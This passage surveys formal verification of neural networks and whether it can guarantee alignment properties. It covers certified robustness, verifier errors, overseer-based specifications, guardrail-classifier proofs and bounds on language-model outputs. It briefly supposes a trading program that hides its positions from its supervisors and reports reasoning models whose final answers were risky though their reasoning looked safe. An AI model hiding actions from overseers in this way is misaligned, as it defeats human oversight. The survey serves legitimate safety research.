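Settling most of a list of chosen instances does not mean that most of a classifier's answers are provably stable. Certified accuracy measures that directly. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen used current certified-training methods to train six image classifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet of slightly larger ones in 200. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

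| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

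A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and people hardly notice it. Yet a network trained to withstand it correctly classifies only 57% of unaltered pictures, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95%, and the verifier can certify only 35% of pictures. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is arguably the greater obstacle in practice, because few developers would accept it in return for stability under such small changes.

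At 2/255, the wider network has better clean accuracy but worse certified accuracy than the standard network. It may not be less robust, because if every image on which verification timed out were stable, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantee in a reasonable time.

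### Attempts at larger networks

The largest networks with deterministic certificates have them because of how the networks were designed. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier's score margin is m and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, no input change with an L2 length below m/K can alter its answer. Raghunathan and colleagues' early certificate also limited a network's sensitivity, but it needed a semidefinite program. A simpler way to bound a deep network's constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if no input triggers the maximum in all ten.

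Hu and colleagues avoid this looseness by using layers that never stretch distances. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In place of ReLUs, they take the absolute value of some of the vector's entries. To combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, they shift some of the entries by one position. They prove that a simple per-channel image filter preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign. They leave out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so their product is also at most 1, and a single run of the network yields both an answer and its certificate.

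The largest of these models have two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1. Another, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255, reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an input image, each value changes by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

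Going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point of certified accuracy at either radius. At 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% with the help of extra, artificially generated training images. At radius 1, the gain over earlier Lipschitz networks is larger, about 8 points, but the result is still well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues obtained with smoothing in 2019. Removing any chance of sampling error from the certificate therefore still means giving up a lot of accuracy.

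Verifiers for ordinary networks also run out of memory, because the standard software keeps all of a network's weights and bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread the work over two. In their largest test, they bounded the output of a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, for L-infinity input changes of up to 0.01. Splitting both the weights and the bound calculations halved the memory needed on each processor. However, this test measured memory use and did not establish any useful property of the network. The method also gives much looser bounds on deeper networks, and with six layers the bounds were off by more than 700.

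Splitting only the storage of the weights leaves the bounds unchanged and reduces peak memory by 34–39%. With this method, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a robustness proof for an image classifier from a competition benchmark whose networks have at most 3.8 million parameters. They also found that the slopes α use more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so distributing the weights alone would not make a very large network verifiable.

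Researchers have begun to compute bounds for language models the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. CORA describes a set of values as a zonotope, which is a central point plus several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. It computes the effect of weighted sums on a zonotope exactly, but each nonlinear step adds an error term. The inputs are boxes of activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so the results do not cover a set of texts. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) pursues a similar representation for large GPT models.

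### Can the proofs be trusted?

Verifiers can have bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck gave none.

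These counts mix false proofs with invalid counterexamples, and they probably miss some false proofs. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The other hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark.

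Rounding is a subtler source of error. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In common 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change a network's output, and two machines may disagree about an input close to the boundary between two labels. A property can therefore hold in exact arithmetic but fail in the program people use. Some tools account for this. The developers of PyRAT, in third place, state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

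Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and recomputed the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they still gave points to the tool that submitted the counterexample, but did not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible without settling which answer is right.

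LipNeXt's certificates also depend on numerical precision. Its training procedure uses an approximation that leaves the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and corrects them after each pass through the data. Such errors compound over many layers. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, the true radius would be about 3% smaller than the certified one. A strict guarantee would have to account for even this modest error.

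A more general remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof lists the cases and gives a set of multipliers for each. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1, which shows that the case contains no violation. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right, and it can use exact fractions. Users would then need to trust the checker instead of the verifier. However, the list of cases can be very long. Several groups have built verifiers that produce proofs, and the organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. In 2026, a tool could still earn full points for reporting that a property holds without supplying a proof.

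## Can the properties that matter for alignment be specified?

Even a proof that anyone can check shows only that the network meets its specification. Most certificates described so far use the same specification, that a label must not change within a norm ball. Researchers favour it because it is easy to write down and applies to any classifier.

### What a robustness certificate leaves out

A norm-ball certificate assumes that the test picture's label is correct. If a wolf has been labelled as a dog, the certificate proves that the network will also label every picture within the norm ball as a dog. Certificates also cover only pictures close to the chosen test pictures. A classifier with ten categories must give one of its ten labels even to a picture that fits none of them, and no certificate about the test pictures limits which label it gives.

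Extending the requirement to every input does not work, because a chain of small steps can connect any two pictures. If no step changed the label, all pictures would get the same label. Katz and colleagues instead defined global robustness in terms of scores, requiring that each score differ by at most ε whenever two inputs are within a distance δ. They checked this by analysing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only on small networks. Even this property does not guarantee correct answers, since a collision-avoidance network that always gave every instruction the same fixed score would satisfy it.

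Rules about what a network should do are harder to get right. One rule that Katz and colleagues checked on the ACAS Xu networks was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring instruction when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The rule had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous instruction, which means that a drone that is already turning may be told to keep turning even though the intruder is distant.

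Experts wrote an incorrect specification for a controller with five inputs. This error was easy to notice because the rule was too strict, so the verifier returned counterexamples for people to examine. When a rule is too lax, the verifier returns a proof, and nobody has a reason to recheck the rule. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition still tested all 45 networks against the original rule, so tools earned points for finding violations that the researchers had accepted nine years earlier.

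The ACAS Xu proofs are also about instructions, not collisions. Whether aircraft that follow the instructions stay apart depends on how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Where researchers have a mathematical model of the movement, they can specify long-run effects. The competition's cersyve benchmark does so for nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. A second network marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to prove two things:

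- Every marked state satisfies the safety constraints.
- From every marked state, the controller's next step leads to another marked state.

Together these guarantee that a system starting in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The proof requires equations for the system's behaviour and a constraint that can be written as a formula. Neither is available for the trading program that hides its positions from its supervisors, because whether it hides anything depends on what the supervisors would have understood.

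### Christiano's three ways around a missing specification

Christiano's first suggestion was to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. A verifier would prove that the fast model never produces an output that the slow model would reject. The slow model could be far too slow to deploy, since developers would not need to run it in everyday use. But someone still has to build the model of the overseer and establish that its judgments are right, so the original problem remains in a somewhat easier form.

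The second suggestion uses amplification to build that trusted model in stages. If the overseer consists of a person working with many copies of an assistant, a trusted model of the person yields a trusted model of the overseer. Developers could use the overseer model to verify a better assistant, combine copies of that assistant into a stronger overseer, and repeat. The first stage still needs a trusted model from another source. Christiano hoped that developers could restrict this stage to a narrow range of questions or to weaker models, or replace the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

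His third suggestion was "verification" without a specification, which relies on a pairing between attacks and certificates. If an adversary has to find a real input on which the model behaves badly, the matching certificate is a list of every input, with a check that the model behaves well on each. The list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is correspondingly hard.

A convex relaxation makes both tasks easier by letting the adversary also use combinations of values that no input can produce, such as x = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0 in the earlier example with two ReLUs. The search becomes a linear program, and the certificate shrinks to a short list of multipliers.

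Christiano proposed keeping the stronger adversary but replacing the formal specification with a catastrophe checker, such as the overseer. Developers would extend the checker to judge attacks that use impossible network states, then train an adversary to find one that the checker would classify as catastrophic. A failed search would give some kind of statistical assurance rather than a traditional certificate. Extending the checker is difficult because a person has little basis for judging whether an impossible state is catastrophic, even though a computer can calculate an output from one, such as h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0. Christiano later proposed pseudo-inputs, which avoid this problem by describing situations in terms that an overseer can understand.

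### What it costs to consult an overseer

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the difficulty of specification ruled out verification unless it was combined with other methods. He accepted that verification could in theory transfer a guarantee from one model to another, but expected this to take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes substantial resources. Someone would also have to extend the overseer's judgments from a limited number of cases to every possible input.

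Christiano replied that if a specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute too. Shah suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano answered that this need not happen if the property is easy and the task is hard, and Shah agreed that the compute required was therefore not a clear obstacle. They did not resolve Shah's point about extending judgments to unfamiliar inputs, which does not depend on compute.

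The worst case is as bad as Shah feared. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only query a model may need a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. The same reasoning applies to an overseer whom the verifier can only question. A verifier can avoid this only if it can analyse the structure of both the model and the specification, so Christiano's trusted model would have to be open to such analysis.

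### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center has since looked for something easier to obtain than a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats quantities as independent by default and revises its estimate when given an argument that they are related.

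Estimating the chance that a dangerous input exists can be much easier than proving that none does. SHA-256, a hash function, turns any file into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its input is 128 bits long and SHA-256 turns it into 256 zeros. There are 2¹²⁸ inputs of that length, and if the output behaves like random bits, each has a chance of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing all zeros. The expected number of dangerous inputs is therefore about 2⁻¹²⁸, or 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Nobody knows a practical way to prove that there are none.

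Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the hope behind this work into a precise conjecture. It considers a property so unlikely in a random circuit that any circuit with it presumably has it for a structural reason. The conjecture is that some fast checker accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, though it may also wrongly accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits. Neural networks probably do not have short proofs of all their true properties, but tolerating some errors might make short explanations possible.

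A proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, but a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong because of a relationship that nobody has pointed out. This is a serious weakness when the concern is malign failure, because a system that competently pursues a goal coordinates many of its internal steps, so assuming that those steps are independent is a poor default. Heuristic arguments also still need a specification. ARC's estimates of catastrophic risk, for example, depend on a test C that recognises a catastrophic output.

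### What researchers have proved about language systems

Text has no natural norm ball because words are discrete, whereas a pixel's brightness can change slightly. Even a small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers have therefore had to choose other sets of inputs or other properties to verify.

Ladner and colleagues describe the safeNLP benchmark, which uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. For each relevant sentence, the designers generated variations by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing. They computed an embedding of 30 numbers for each variation and found the smallest box containing all of them. The property to verify is that a small network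 with 128 ReLUs assigns every point in the box to the correct one of two classes.

The competition's winner solved this benchmark completely, but the proofs start from the embedding and do not cover the much larger model that computes it. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. The classifier also only recognises the question "Are you human?", so a proof about it does not show that the chatbot then answers honestly.

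Guardrail classifiers, which companies use to detect harmful requests to language models, raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three of them, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. They verified only the last step, which computes a weighted sum of the final activations xᵢ and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. If each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

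b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

where the wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant. This bound is exact, because each term can reach its minimum independently. If the resulting score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box as harmful.

Kezins and colleagues built their boxes around the activations from 10,000 known harmful prompts. Every configuration failed, which they present as proof of safety holes in all three classifiers. But some of those prompts already received scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. An ordinary test had therefore found real failures, and any box that contains such a prompt must fail. The proof adds little to that test, and its counterexamples are points in activation space that nobody can turn back into text.

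The boxes also define harm poorly. For the Llama classifier, a single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23 of 100 other harmful prompts, because a new prompt falls outside the box if it exceeds the earlier range in even one of thousands of dimensions. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover kinds of harm missing from the original prompts.

They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Yet in an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts and the BERT classifier had caught 86. Such large differences suggest that the fitted distributions describe harmful prompts poorly, even though the calculation itself is exact.

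*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a complete language model gives an acceptable response to a given prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER follows the most probable unfinished branch first and tests each finished response with an automatic check, called an oracle. If responses with a total probability of 0.62 have passed, responses with a total of 0.11 have failed, and the rest are unresolved, the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.62 and 0.89. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

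In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, a prompt counts as safe if responses that pass the check make up at least 90% of the model's output probability, and as risky if they make up less. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, BEAVER classified 142 as safe and 54 as risky for Qwen3-4B, and left 104 undecided. For Gemma-3-12B, it classified one as safe and 281 as risky. Each prompt took about two minutes. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

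These guarantees cover real models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than exact verifiers can handle. They are possible because each concerns a single prompt and a response of at most 32 tokens. A prompt classified as safe may still produce a violation one time in ten, so even a perfect score would fall well short of Christiano's requirement. The method also stops at branches below a chosen probability, called the tolerance, but the probabilities of many tiny branches can add up. For Gemma on the toxicity prompts, an average of 29% of the probability remained unresolved.

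BEAVER uses a check selected by the user as its specification. For toxicity, the check is another neural network, and a response fails if that network gives it a score of at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantee is relative to the chosen check. If the toxicity network misses an insult, BEAVER will count the insult as acceptable.

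### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The cersyve benchmark is a small version of this framework, with equations of motion as its world model.

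The case for this approach is that people care about effects, and a formula over a network's outputs cannot mention effects unless something connects the two. A world model provides that connection, so a specification can refer to the distance between two aircraft or the concentration of a chemical. The proof can also be about a plan the AI system proposes, so nobody needs to analyse the network that produced it. Experts can also examine a world model and a specification, which they cannot do with a billion weights.

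Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that a proof is about symbols, and that it holds in the physical world only as far as our model of that world is accurate. Engineers can model some machines well, but the threats that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens or the manipulation of people, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely enough. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also doubts that AI will make formal verification much more powerful in time to help.

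A world model can allow for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting it exactly, and the guarantee holds as long as reality stays within that range. This helps with aircraft, because physics limits how sharply they can turn. But a wider range makes the property harder to prove, just as a looser relaxation does. A model broad enough to include everything people might do after reading a message would probably allow a catastrophe after almost any message, so the verifier could not prove even a harmless one safe. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose systems that talk to people than for controllers of well-understood equipment.

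### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

Dickson's doubt about AI assistance now looks weaker for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

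Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it matters little if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model has to try again. He expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification correctly.

The 2026 proofs fit that expectation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 points at which a test program calls a library, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. According to OpenNET, software generated the specifications from existing tests that feed random data to the libraries.

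Automatic generation was possible because a crash is undesirable in almost any program, whatever its purpose. The absence of crashes resembles stability within a norm ball in this respect. A library could satisfy this property and still return the wrong answer to every request, unless one of its assertions caught the mistake. Claude did prove a more specific property of the Linux kernel's compression code, that it follows a published standard, but people had written that standard decades earlier.

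An existing program can also supply the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes code written for the proof system Rocq and generates a theorem that any correct translation into another system, Lean, must satisfy. Nobody has to write the specification, but the method works only where a trusted original exists. Deriving a specification from ordinary language is much harder. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, call turning informal and ambiguous requirements into formal specifications the key remaining challenge, even for conventional software.

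Christiano's slow model of the overseer would be the closest thing alignment has to a trusted original. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the work of verifying a fast model against it, but the proofs would not show that the slow model's judgments are correct in unfamiliar situations.
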